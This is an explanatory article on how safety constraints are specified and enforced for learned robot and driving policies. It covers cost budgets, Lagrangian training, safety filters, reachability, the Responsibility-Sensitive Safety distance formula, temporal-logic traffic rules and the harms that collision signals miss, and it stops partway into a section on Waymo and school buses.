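# Specifying safety constraints for learned robot policies

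## How a learned robot policy is given a safety constraint

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A safety constraint separately specifies what the robot must not do while collecting that reward, in a form that a computer can evaluate. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies under constraints, usually uses a second number called a cost signal, which is positive at steps where something unsafe happens and zero otherwise.

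A robot arm in a kitchen might receive a reward of one point for every full cup of coffee it sets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes how such an arm could pour so fast that the cup overflows, or pull a mug out of a cupboard and bring other dishes down with it. An engineer who worries mainly about the arm hitting furniture could add a cost of 1 for every step in which the simulator registers a contact. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks for safe learning, gives a similar example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision.

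### A budget for unsafe steps

The simplest way to use a cost signal is to multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. This can fail if the car earns so much reward for trips that reckless driving is still worthwhile after the penalties. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, adds that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the collision rate they want. If the penalty is too small, the policy will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing.

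They proposed that researchers standardise on an older formalism, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the designer fixes the acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour and leaves the size of the fine to the algorithm. For an episode of T steps, with reward rₜ and cost cₜ at step t, the problem is:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, and d is the budget, the largest average total cost the designer will accept. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, each unsafe step costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and d is 25, so a policy can be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average and still satisfy the constraint. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark, also uses 25 and describes a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted formulation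 in the field. A designer can also set a separate budget for each of several kinds of harm, or cap the probability of an episode with a very high total cost.

The E in the constraint denotes an expectation, so the constraint limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode, not the number in any single episode. Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 average 25, which is within budget. This may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against soft furniture, but it is hard to defend for a car. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) objects to CMDPs because a policy can satisfy the average and still fail catastrophically on a single run.

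### How training enforces the budget

The standard baseline is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part adds a multiplier, λ, which acts as the price of one unit of cost. Write J_R for the policy's average total reward and J_C for its average total cost. Training then pushes the policy toward higher values of

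J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes. The policy runs for a batch of episodes. In the example configuration in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, a batch is 20,000 steps, or twenty episodes of 1,000 steps. The algorithm averages the cost per episode, compares it with the budget, and moves the multiplier by a step size η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

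Suppose the budget is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. If it was 1.00, it is now 1.15, so each unsafe step cancels 1.15 points of reward instead of 1. If the next batch also has a cost of 40, λ rises to 1.30. Once the policy is careful enough that its cost falls to 10 per episode, the same rule lowers λ by 0.15. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the policy for unsafe steps.

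This rule responds with a lag. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit of 25, so by the time the cost falls to 25, λ may already be higher than it needs to be. The policy then overcorrects, λ drifts down, and unsafe behaviour returns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes constraint violations during training to these oscillations. To reduce them, it updates λ with a PID controller, a method from control engineering that responds to the size and rate of change of an error as well as its accumulated total.

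On benchmarks, the basic method, PPO-Lagrangian, mostly stays within its cost budget but gives up reward to do so. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, and counted a policy as safe when its average cost stayed under 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases. PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward was safe in 50%, which is decent evidence for using a budget rather than a fixed penalty. But PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level.

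How much reward a policy gives up to meet a constraint depends heavily on the cost budget, which designers often choose with little to go on. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a small simulated robot to drive to a series of goals around hazard zones. With the plain update rule, the robot ended with an average cost of 9.1 and a total reward of 6.6 under a budget of 10, and a cost of 25.5 and a reward of 22.8 under a budget of 25. With the PID rule, which is meant to be steadier, it ended with a cost of 27.5 under the budget of 10.

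Results in driving were worse. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with a budget of 25 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the hardest setting, with dense traffic on a large map, 39.2% of 500 test episodes went over 25, and 31.6% went over 100. The episodes over 100 alone put the average above 31, so these policies missed the budget even though a CMDP applies it only to the average. They had trained for a million steps, compared with 500 million in the experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, and longer training might have helped.

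### When the crash is already certain

Tetteh and Fleming point out that in common driving benchmarks a car closing in on a barrier incurs no cost until it hits, and that PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier only after the episodes are over. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s toward a wall that it cannot steer around, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 100 / 10 = 10 metres. If the policy starts to brake with 8 metres left, the car will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s, even if it brakes as hard as it can. The crash is certain from the moment braking starts, but the cost signal stays at zero until impact.

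Control theorists distinguish the failure set from the unsafe set. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here the car touching the wall. The unsafe set contains the failure set and every other state from which failure can no longer be avoided, so at 10 m/s it includes every position less than 10 metres from the wall. Much of the literature calls the unsafe set the backward reachable set or tube, because finding it means working backward from failure.

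*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses a car driving through a forest to show that the unsafe set depends on the vehicle, while the failure set, defined by the trees, is the same for every vehicle. If the car from the braking example is on ice, where it can slow by only 2 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 10 metres to 25, although the wall is in the same place. The idea also applies to robots other than vehicles. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even while all of them are still inside.

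Qadri and colleagues prove that the choice between the two sets makes no difference to a planner with perfect foresight. Any plan that avoids the failure set must also avoid the unsafe set, since entering the unsafe set leads to failure, and any plan that avoids the unsafe set also avoids the failure set inside it. A learner starts without this foresight. PPO-Lagrangian trains a second predictor, often called a cost critic, to estimate how much cost will follow from each state. Over many crashes, high estimates spread back from the moment of impact to the states before it. A policy trained only on collision flags can therefore learn to brake early, but it has to crash first. Ray and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of standard methods that neither build a model of the world nor store past experience, because these methods must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

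### Checking actions while the robot runs

Setting the budget to zero to rule out failures works badly with the multiplier, because measured cost never falls below zero and so λ can rise but never come down. People who need every run to be safe usually use a safety filter instead, a component separate from the policy that checks each proposed action and replaces those that would lead to failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, describes a filter as a monitor that evaluates the command and an intervention that substitutes another command if it fails the check.

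A filter for the car in front of the wall could run ten times a second. The policy proposes to hold the car's speed at 10 m/s, which would move it one metre before the next check. With 11.2 metres left, this would leave 10.2 metres, more than the car's stopping distance, so the filter allows the command. At the next check, the same proposal would leave 9.2 metres, so the filter replaces it with full braking, and the car stops 20 centimetres short of the wall. If the filter checked only for states in the failure set, it would approve every command until the last tenth of a second, which is why filters need the unsafe set. For simple systems, an engineer can derive that set by hand, as *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) does from stopping distances. For other systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the set, or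 a neural network can approximate it.

Real filters work under worse conditions than the one in the car example. If the position reading had been a tenth of a second old, the car would have needed another metre, but it had only 20 centimetres to spare. According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs fresh estimates of the robot's position with reliable error bounds, a corrective action that is physically possible, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Research has nonetheless moved on to machines with much more complex dynamics than a car's. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a filter to a walking humanoid. When the robot is at risk of failure, the filter chooses the command that gives it the largest safety margin under the worst disturbance.

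Training under a budget and filtering at run time therefore enforce a constraint differently. PPO-Lagrangian changes the policy during training. After that, the multiplier is no longer used and nothing checks the policy's actions on the road, so its safety depends on what it learned from the situations it encountered in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking such methods for a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need additional safeguards during and after training. A filter leaves the policy unchanged and can be applied to commands from almost any source, including a person with a joystick. It fails when its model of the robot is wrong, for example when it assumes dry-road braking on ice.

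The two can also work together, with the filter running during training so that the robot never crashes while it learns. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not, in principle, limit the policy's performance, as researchers had long suspected it would. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the filter intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe, every safe action remains available, and the best policy in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy in the unfiltered one. In tests on standard simulated tasks, they saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or beat that of policies trained without a filter. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which few robots will ever have.

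### Who supplies the constraint

All of these methods need a person to specify the constraint. In a CMDP, a person chooses the cost function and the budget. In the proof by Oh and colleagues, the failure set is given as part of the problem, alongside the reward. The kitchen arm from the earlier example incurs a cost of 1 for every contact with furniture. Its owner could train it until the contacts stay within budget, or install a flawless filter that prevents them all, and the arm could still pour coffee on the table, because no state with spilled coffee is in the failure set.

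In 2019, Ray and colleagues responded to the objection that constrained learning was "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", since a badly designed cost function does as much harm as a badly designed reward. They replied that a machine can learn a cost function from people's behaviour and feedback, just as it can learn a reward. They also conjectured that a learned cost function would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building.

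Specifying a constraint is separate from enforcing it, and there are several ways to specify one. An engineer can write the constraint in code, as a collision flag, a minimum distance or a traffic rule. An algorithm can infer it from people's safe behaviour or from their corrections to the robot. A classifier can learn to recognise failures in camera images. A user can also state the constraint in ordinary language, which a model then connects to the scene. A multiplier or a filter will enforce whichever constraint it receives, including a wrong one, so the robot's safety depends heavily on who or what supplies it.

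## Constraints written by hand: costs, distances and traffic rules

In most published experiments, an engineer writes the constraint in a few lines of code. The code usually runs inside a simulator, which holds the exact position and speed of every object, so a rule such as "stay out of this circle" takes a single comparison. The CRAX benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues has good examples of such code, and the cost functions of its eight tasks cover five kinds of constraint.

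### Five kinds of cost function

The table gives one example of each kind. The benchmark also multiplies each cost by a fixed weight.

| Constraint | Task | Cost at each step | What the code reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A small robot drives to a series of goals among round hazard zones | max(0, 1 − d/r) for each zone, where d is the distance to the zone's centre and r is its radius | Positions of the robot and the zones |
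| Velocity | A humanoid moves forward under a speed limit | 1 if the speed is over the limit, otherwise 0 | Speed |
| Height | A humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling | max(0, h − h_max)/δ, where h is its height, h_max is the limit and δ sets how steeply the cost rises | Height of the body |
| Contact | A six-legged robot walks with certain feet off the floor | The number of those feet touching the floor | Contact between feet and floor |
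| Boundary | A small robot drives in circles inside an arena | 1 if the robot is outside the arena, otherwise 0 | Position of the robot |

The hazard formula assigns a robot a cost near 0 at the edge of a zone, 0.5 halfway to the centre, and 1 at the centre. The boundary formula assigns the same cost to a robot one centimetre outside the arena as to one a metre outside.

A constraint's threshold matters as much as its formula. At the easiest level of the height task, the limit is 1.30 metres. A policy that Tomilin and colleagues trained without any constraint still stayed within the cost budget at that level, so the constraint rules out almost nothing the robot would otherwise do. At the hardest level, the limit is 1.00 metre, and the humanoid has to crouch.

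A cost function also applies only to the objects specified in it. In another CRAX task, a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazard zones. The cost function penalizes the robot only when the robot itself enters a zone, so a policy can push the block into one without penalty.

CRAX takes its navigation tasks from the Safety Gym family, in which each simulated lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, such as hazards or goals, so the policy never has to work out which objects are dangerous. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the lidar readings with small camera images, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without a constraint. On the other three, policies earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget.

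Driving simulators such as MetaDrive typically assign a cost of 1 when the car hits another vehicle or an object, and 1 when it leaves the road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, used the same yes-or-no cost for six tasks, including a car that must not crash or leave the road, a quadrotor that must stay in its permitted airspace and a robot arm that must push a green cube without hitting a red one. They also kept the same limit throughout on the future cost that the algorithm predicted from each state. By their calculation, this limit made the policy account for at least the next 100 steps.

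### Binary or dense costs

A binary cost like this is easy to write and interpret, since a budget of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. But the policy learns nothing from a near miss. A dense cost is nonzero at many more steps and typically depends on the distance to the danger.

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested whether a dense cost could eliminate violations. They used PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older algorithm that, at each update, looks for the best small change to the policy whose estimated cost stays within the limit. With a binary cost and a budget of zero, both algorithms kept violating the constraint in Safety Gym. Setting the budget to −1 eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and had no effect on PPO-Lagrangian.

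They then wrote a dense cost. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t, the cost is

max(0, d(t−1) − d(t))

A robot that moves from 1.0 metres to 0.9 metres away from a hazard incurs a cost of 0.1, and a robot that stands still or moves away incurs none. CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations under this cost, but this lowered its reward. PPO-Lagrangian ended up with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. The cost is very conservative because it penalizes every approach to a hazard, even a harmless one from the other side of the arena. In an arena full of hazards, a robot can hardly reach a goal without getting closer to one.

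The other hand-made versions had their own problems:

- **Without the max.** Moving away now earned back what approaching had cost, and neither algorithm reached zero violations. Over a whole episode these charges add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot can therefore drive straight through a hazard and pay nothing, provided it finishes as far from a hazard as it began.
- **A flat charge of 1 for every step that did not increase the distance.** CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but reward collapsed for both.
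- **A wide safety margin around each hazard.** A threefold margin produced zero violations with both algorithms, again at a heavy cost in reward. The designer also has to know the size of the hazard and the robot's distance from it at every step.

None of these penalties let both algorithms avoid all violations and still earn a good reward. A penalty strong enough to keep the robot out of the hazard tends to discourage useful movement elsewhere, and the two algorithms react differently to the same penalty.

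He and colleagues therefore used a search program to design an extra cost to add to the original one. Each of 50 candidates was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers that took only hazard sensor readings as input. The program trained both algorithms with every candidate, kept the five candidates with the fewest violations, altered them at random and repeated the process. The best candidate assigned a high cost to positions right beside a hazard and very little elsewhere. With it, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task and on variants with a different goal, obstacle or wheeled robot, though still with some loss of reward. On a four-legged robot, CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the extra cost.

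The search ranked candidates by how often the trained robots violated the original cost function, so it can improve the shape of a constraint an engineer has already written, but it cannot add one the engineer forgot.

Some newer benchmarks combine a hard limit with a graded buffer zone in front of it. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) scores force, heat and position separately. In one episode, a robot arm lifts a pot, so a measure of task completion alone would record a success. On the way, however, the arm spends a long time in the buffer zone for heat without triggering a stop, and midway through the episode it also crosses a hard spatial boundary.

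### Hand-written conditions for a large robot model

The policies described so far are mostly small networks that learn one task from scratch. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. VLAs learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, which show the robot how to do a task but may contain few examples of what to avoid.

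Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained such a model under a CMDP in simulated homes, where it had to find and fetch objects. They first wrote down the safety requirements as conditions that the simulator could check. They then built scenes likely to provoke violations, trained the model with a cost for each violation, and tested it on further scenes designed to expose failures. The conditions covered five kinds of trouble:

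- bumping around in a tight corner
- hitting something that has passed out of the camera's view
- knocking over fragile items near the target
- dislodging an object that is precariously balanced
- touching dangerous equipment

A simulator can check all of these because it tracks every object, including those the robot cannot see. Training in a simulator is also more practical. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that trials on physical robots are expensive and that a robot's unsafe exploration has consequences that a language model's bad sentences do not.

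SafeVLA cut the total cost of violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose by 3.85%. This is strong evidence that a limit on hand-written costs can work for large models as well as small ones. It also shows that improving safety need not reduce task success, at least when the starting policy is as unsafe as this one was.

It is less clear how widely the result applies. The developers report that the safe behaviour carried over to unfamiliar scenes and tasks, but *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) argues that this kind of training imposes no hard constraint outside the training scenarios, and relies on a run-time filter for safety instead.

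Later methods have improved on these results. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, with a success rate 0.13 higher. It estimates which states are still recoverable and uses this to switch between pursuing the task and returning to safety. It also replaces hand-written cost labels with scores from a vision-language model. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps a collision cost but trains the policy inside a learned video model, which predicts the collisions an action would lead to.

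### A following distance with a proof

Some handwritten driving rules come with a mathematical proof. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that a company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

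RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided other drivers stay within reasonable limits. No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the vehicles on all sides drive into it. RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could hurt others. It turns that duty into formulas for keeping a distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action.

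The simplest formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at a rate of at most a during that time and then braking at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at up to b_max. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

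Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it responds, plus another 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

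Most of that gap exists because the formula requires the rear car to brake only half as hard as the front car might. If the rear car also had to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 12.8 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops five metres sooner than the formula allows for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. A designer could rule this out by treating the front car's braking as unlimited, but the gap would then grow to 65.4 metres, as if every moving car ahead were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose these numbers, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

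The formula comes with a required response. When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for up to ρ seconds. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it comes to a stop before then, it must stay stopped. The proof is by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap and follows this rule cannot hit the car in front before the gap is safe again, and from that point the same argument applies. When several cars are nearby, the controller calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and obeys the strictest. The rule can therefore serve as a safety filter for any driving policy, or as a cost of 1 for each step when the gap is below d_min.

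Two cars heading toward each other in one lane need a different formula, because both must stop. With the same numbers and both cars braking at 4 m/s², each needs 65.4 metres to stop, so they must be about 131 metres apart. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, gives separate safety theorems for the two cases, assuming that a car must stop completely before switching between forward and reverse.

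All of this depends on accurate measurements of the distance to the vehicle ahead, the speed and lane of both vehicles, and how well the car's own brakes will grip. If the front car is doing 15 m/s but the sensors report 20, the formula still gives 40.4 metres, when the safe gap is 51.3.

### Rules about the order of events

A following-distance rule depends only on the positions and speeds of two cars at one moment, but many traffic rules also depend on what happened earlier. A car that crosses the line at a stop sign at 2 m/s is obeying the law if it has just stopped and is pulling away, but not if it slowed from 10 m/s without stopping. The position and speed are the same in both cases, so a cost function that uses only those two values assigns both the same cost.

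Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic, a version suited to robots and cars, applies these words to measured quantities. Let t₁ be the time at which the car comes within two metres of the stop line, t₂ the time at which it crosses, and v its speed. If anything up to 0.1 m/s counts as stationary, the stop-sign rule is:

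eventually, between t₁ and t₂, v ≤ 0.1

A computer can check whether this is true and calculate the margin, called the robustness score, which is positive when the car obeys the rule and negative when the car breaks it. For "v ≤ 0.1" at a single moment, the score is 0.1 − v. "Eventually" takes the highest score in the period, because the car has to meet the condition only once. A car that comes to a complete stop scores 0.1, a car that slows to 1.5 m/s scores −1.4, and a car that goes through at 10 m/s scores −9.9. "Always" takes the lowest score, so under the rule "always stop at stop signs", the score for a whole journey is the score at its worst junction.

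To turn the rule into a cost, an engineer adds a monitor, a small program that records whether the car has stopped since t₁. When the car crosses the line, the monitor assigns a cost of 1 if the score is negative, or a cost equal to the shortfall, which is 1.4 for the rolling stop. The policy also needs access to the monitor's record. Without it, the policy can't tell whether a car waiting at the line has already stopped and may go.

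Before the car makes a manoeuvre, a filter predicts where the manoeuvre would take it, calculates the score of that prediction and rejects the manoeuvre if the score is negative. The filter has to look well ahead because the car still needs ten metres to stop, as it did in the wall example, although the rule concerns only the last two metres.

A single hand-written safety margin can both define the training cost and filter actions at run time. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a function that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle minus a required minimum. During training, the robot receives a cost of 1 whenever the margin is zero or less. At run time, a filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts the margin after each and subtracts an allowance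 for prediction error. It then picks from the actions with the largest positive margins, or takes the action with the highest margin if none is positive.

The filter gave a better balance of reward and violations than six other methods in tests on two simulated robots, with gravity, friction and mass outside the range used in training. It had to run its full check 7% to 29% of the time, depending on the task. The calculation requires the relevant features of the surroundings, such as where the obstacles are, to be known already.

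For the stop-sign rule, perception has to find the sign, locate the line and measure speed to within about 0.1 m/s. If a tree hides the sign, t₁ never occurs, so the monitor records no violation when the car drives through. A rule about stopped school buses fails the same way if the detector misses the bus's flashing lights.

### When rules conflict

Two rules that are each sensible can be impossible to obey together. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car on a road with a solid centre line. If the car brakes in its lane, it will hit the cyclist at 3 m/s. If it brakes and swerves, it will miss the cyclist but cross the line by 0.6 metres. If the designer had given collisions a weight of 1 per m/s and line crossings a weight of 10 per metre, the penalty would be 3 for hitting the cyclist and 6 for swerving, so the car would stay in its lane and hit the cyclist.

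A rulebook, a format that Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, ranks the rules instead of weighting them. The planner first compares the options on the highest rule and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. With collisions ranked above lane markings, the car swerves, even if it has to cross the line by two metres. The ranking can also leave two rules unordered, in which case the planner can't rank some pairs of options and needs another way to choose between them. The designer no longer has to decide how to weigh metres against metres per second, but must be sure of the order. If staying behind the line always outranks making progress, a car behind a broken-down van will wait indefinitely.

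The driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 ranks its scoring criteria in two levels. At the top are four pass-or-fail rules: cause no collision, stay on the drivable area, drive in the right direction and obey traffic lights. Below them is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. The benchmark multiplies the two levels together, so breaking any rule reduces the scene's score to zero.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used this benchmark to compare two ways of training a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to drive. The first used the benchmark score as the reward. The second used only the lower level as the reward, and gave collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction each a binary cost with its own multiplier and a target of at most 1% violations. They left out traffic lights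 because the model almost always obeyed them. The table shows results on real scenes not used in training.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| Benchmark score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| Separate constraints | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| Separate constraints, PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |
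| Rule-based planner | 94.4% | 98.8% | 0.834 |

Training directly on the score made collisions more common. The algorithm generates several plans for the same scene and learns from the differences in their scores. If every plan breaks a rule, they all score zero, so the algorithm can't learn that clipping the kerb is better than driving into a building. With separate costs, a plan that breaks one rule still gets credit for obeying the others. A score that works for judging a finished drive can therefore be a poor training signal.

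Even with separate constraints, the model missed the 99% target for both collisions and the drivable area. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions in 85.3% of cases and stayed on the drivable area in 83.0%. The multipliers also do not rank the rules by importance, as a rulebook does. Early in training, nearly all the weight went to the drivable area because the model broke that rule most often. The weight on collisions rose sharply only after collisions became more frequent. Girgis and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, and for training it probably is, but it means that the priorities at any moment depended on which rule the model was breaking, regardless of which harm was worse.

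The rule-based planner in the last row, an older program with no learned policy, had the highest overall score. Some of its lead may come from better information, because it got the positions of the road and other vehicles directly from the benchmark, while the learned model worked from camera images.

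## What collision and failure signals leave out

An engineer who writes a cost function has to decide in advance which events are unsafe, while someone standing next to the robot can judge events as they happen, with the whole scene in view. The function will therefore sometimes assign zero cost to behavior that makes the bystander shout at the robot to stop, or a rising cost to behavior the bystander sees nothing wrong with.

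A collision flag records a crash only when it happens, so it stays at zero while a car brakes too late to miss a wall. The same problem is harder to calculate for household robots. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot can run out of safe options before a safeguard intervenes. The safeguard may detect the danger too slowly, or its fallback may not suit what the robot is carrying. Freezing is usually safe for an arm with an empty hand, but an arm that freezes while tipping a kettle will keep pouring.

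### Harm without a collision

Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can touch nothing except the lamp and still drag the pitcher to the floor. A penalty based on the distance between the arm and the pitcher would be zero throughout. An engineer could add a penalty for anything that hits the floor, but it would apply only as the pitcher broke, and it would also apply to a dropped cushion.

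A contact check also misses spills, as with the coffee-pouring arm, and a simulator that models the drink as part of the cup cannot represent them. A car can pass a cyclist at 50 km/h with 20 centimetres to spare, or cross an empty junction on a red light, without triggering a collision signal. The near miss may frighten the cyclist into giving up road cycling for good, and a car that runs red lights may later do so at a junction that isn't empty.

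A CMDP also misses harm that happens after an episode ends, because it counts costs only within the episode. A robot that fries an egg and leaves the pan on a lit hob has a total cost of zero. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot's safety obligations should carry over from one task to the next until the surroundings are safe. For example, a robot that receives a new request while holding a hot drink should put the drink down first.

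### Harmless contact and unequal harms

Most housework involves contact. If an arm makes twenty decisions a second and each step of contact with furniture has a cost of 1, wiping the table for a minute has a cost of 1,200, which is 48 times a budget of 25. The policy can satisfy that constraint only by leaving the table dirty. Exempting the table would also let the arm punch it without penalty. A limit on force is better, but the right limit differs between a table, a window and a person's shoulder, and a robot that helps people out of bed has to press quite hard on a shoulder.

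Binary costs also give very different harms the same value. The usual driving cost is 1 for hitting a traffic cone or a bus, at any speed. Adding the cost at every step of contact can even rank a minor collision as worse than a serious one, because the total measures how long contact lasts. At ten steps a second, a car that scrapes along a crash barrier for three seconds has a cost of 30, while a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h may be in contact for a single step and have a cost of 1. Weights can correct this if the simulator distinguishes pedestrians from barriers and the engineer is willing to assign a weight to each.

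### Context and the people present

An action's safety often depends on facts that a contact log does not record. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot near electronics should move a cup of water differently from an empty cup. Metal and plastic also pose different risks near a microwave.

The paper's most interesting example is about history. A robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a pale chair. The cloth is now folded, so its appearance does not show whether any paint remains, and a "cleaned" entry in the robot's task record does not prove that the cleaning worked. The paper proposes a test with washable paint in which the final scene is always the same, but the robot has either verified the cleaning, left it unfinished or merely recorded it as complete. A cost function that depends only on the current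 scene would have the same value in all three versions.

Collision and failure signals also leave out what the people in the room want. One resident may want the robot to stay out of the bedroom at night, while another depends on it to bring water there. If the robot moves the same way in both homes, a cost function with no input for the resident's wishes will score it the same in both and be wrong in one of them.

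### What an average hides

Even if a cost function correctly identifies every unsafe step, a constraint on the average per episode can allow an episode that is unsafe throughout. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy can complete 39 episodes with no unsafe steps, then one in which every step is unsafe, and still satisfy the constraint because the average over the 40 episodes is exactly 25.

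The Lagrangian multiplier does not reliably discourage such a policy either. Suppose each episode has a 1-in-40 chance of disaster, and the algorithm updates λ after every twenty episodes with a step size of 0.01. A batch has a (39/40)²⁰, or about 60%, chance of containing no disaster, in which case the measured cost is zero and λ falls by 0.25. After a batch with one disaster, the measured cost is 50 and λ rises by 0.25. Most updates therefore relax the penalty, and over many batches the rises and falls cancel out.

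A designer can instead limit the average over the worst 5% of episodes. The table applies both measures to three invented policies.

| Policy | Average cost | Average over the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Brushes against soft furniture for 25 steps in every episode | 25 | 25 |
| 39 clean episodes in 40, and one with 1,000 unsafe steps | 25 | 500 |
| Kills a pedestrian in every episode, which ends on impact | 1 | 1 |

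The stricter measure separates the first policy from the second. It doesn't help with the policy that kills pedestrians, because those episodes end after at most one unsafe step. The cost assigned to that single step is wrong, and changing the statistic cannot correct it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In a long-running case on American roads, cars repeatedly broke a safety rule without hitting anyone. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross. Other states have similar laws.

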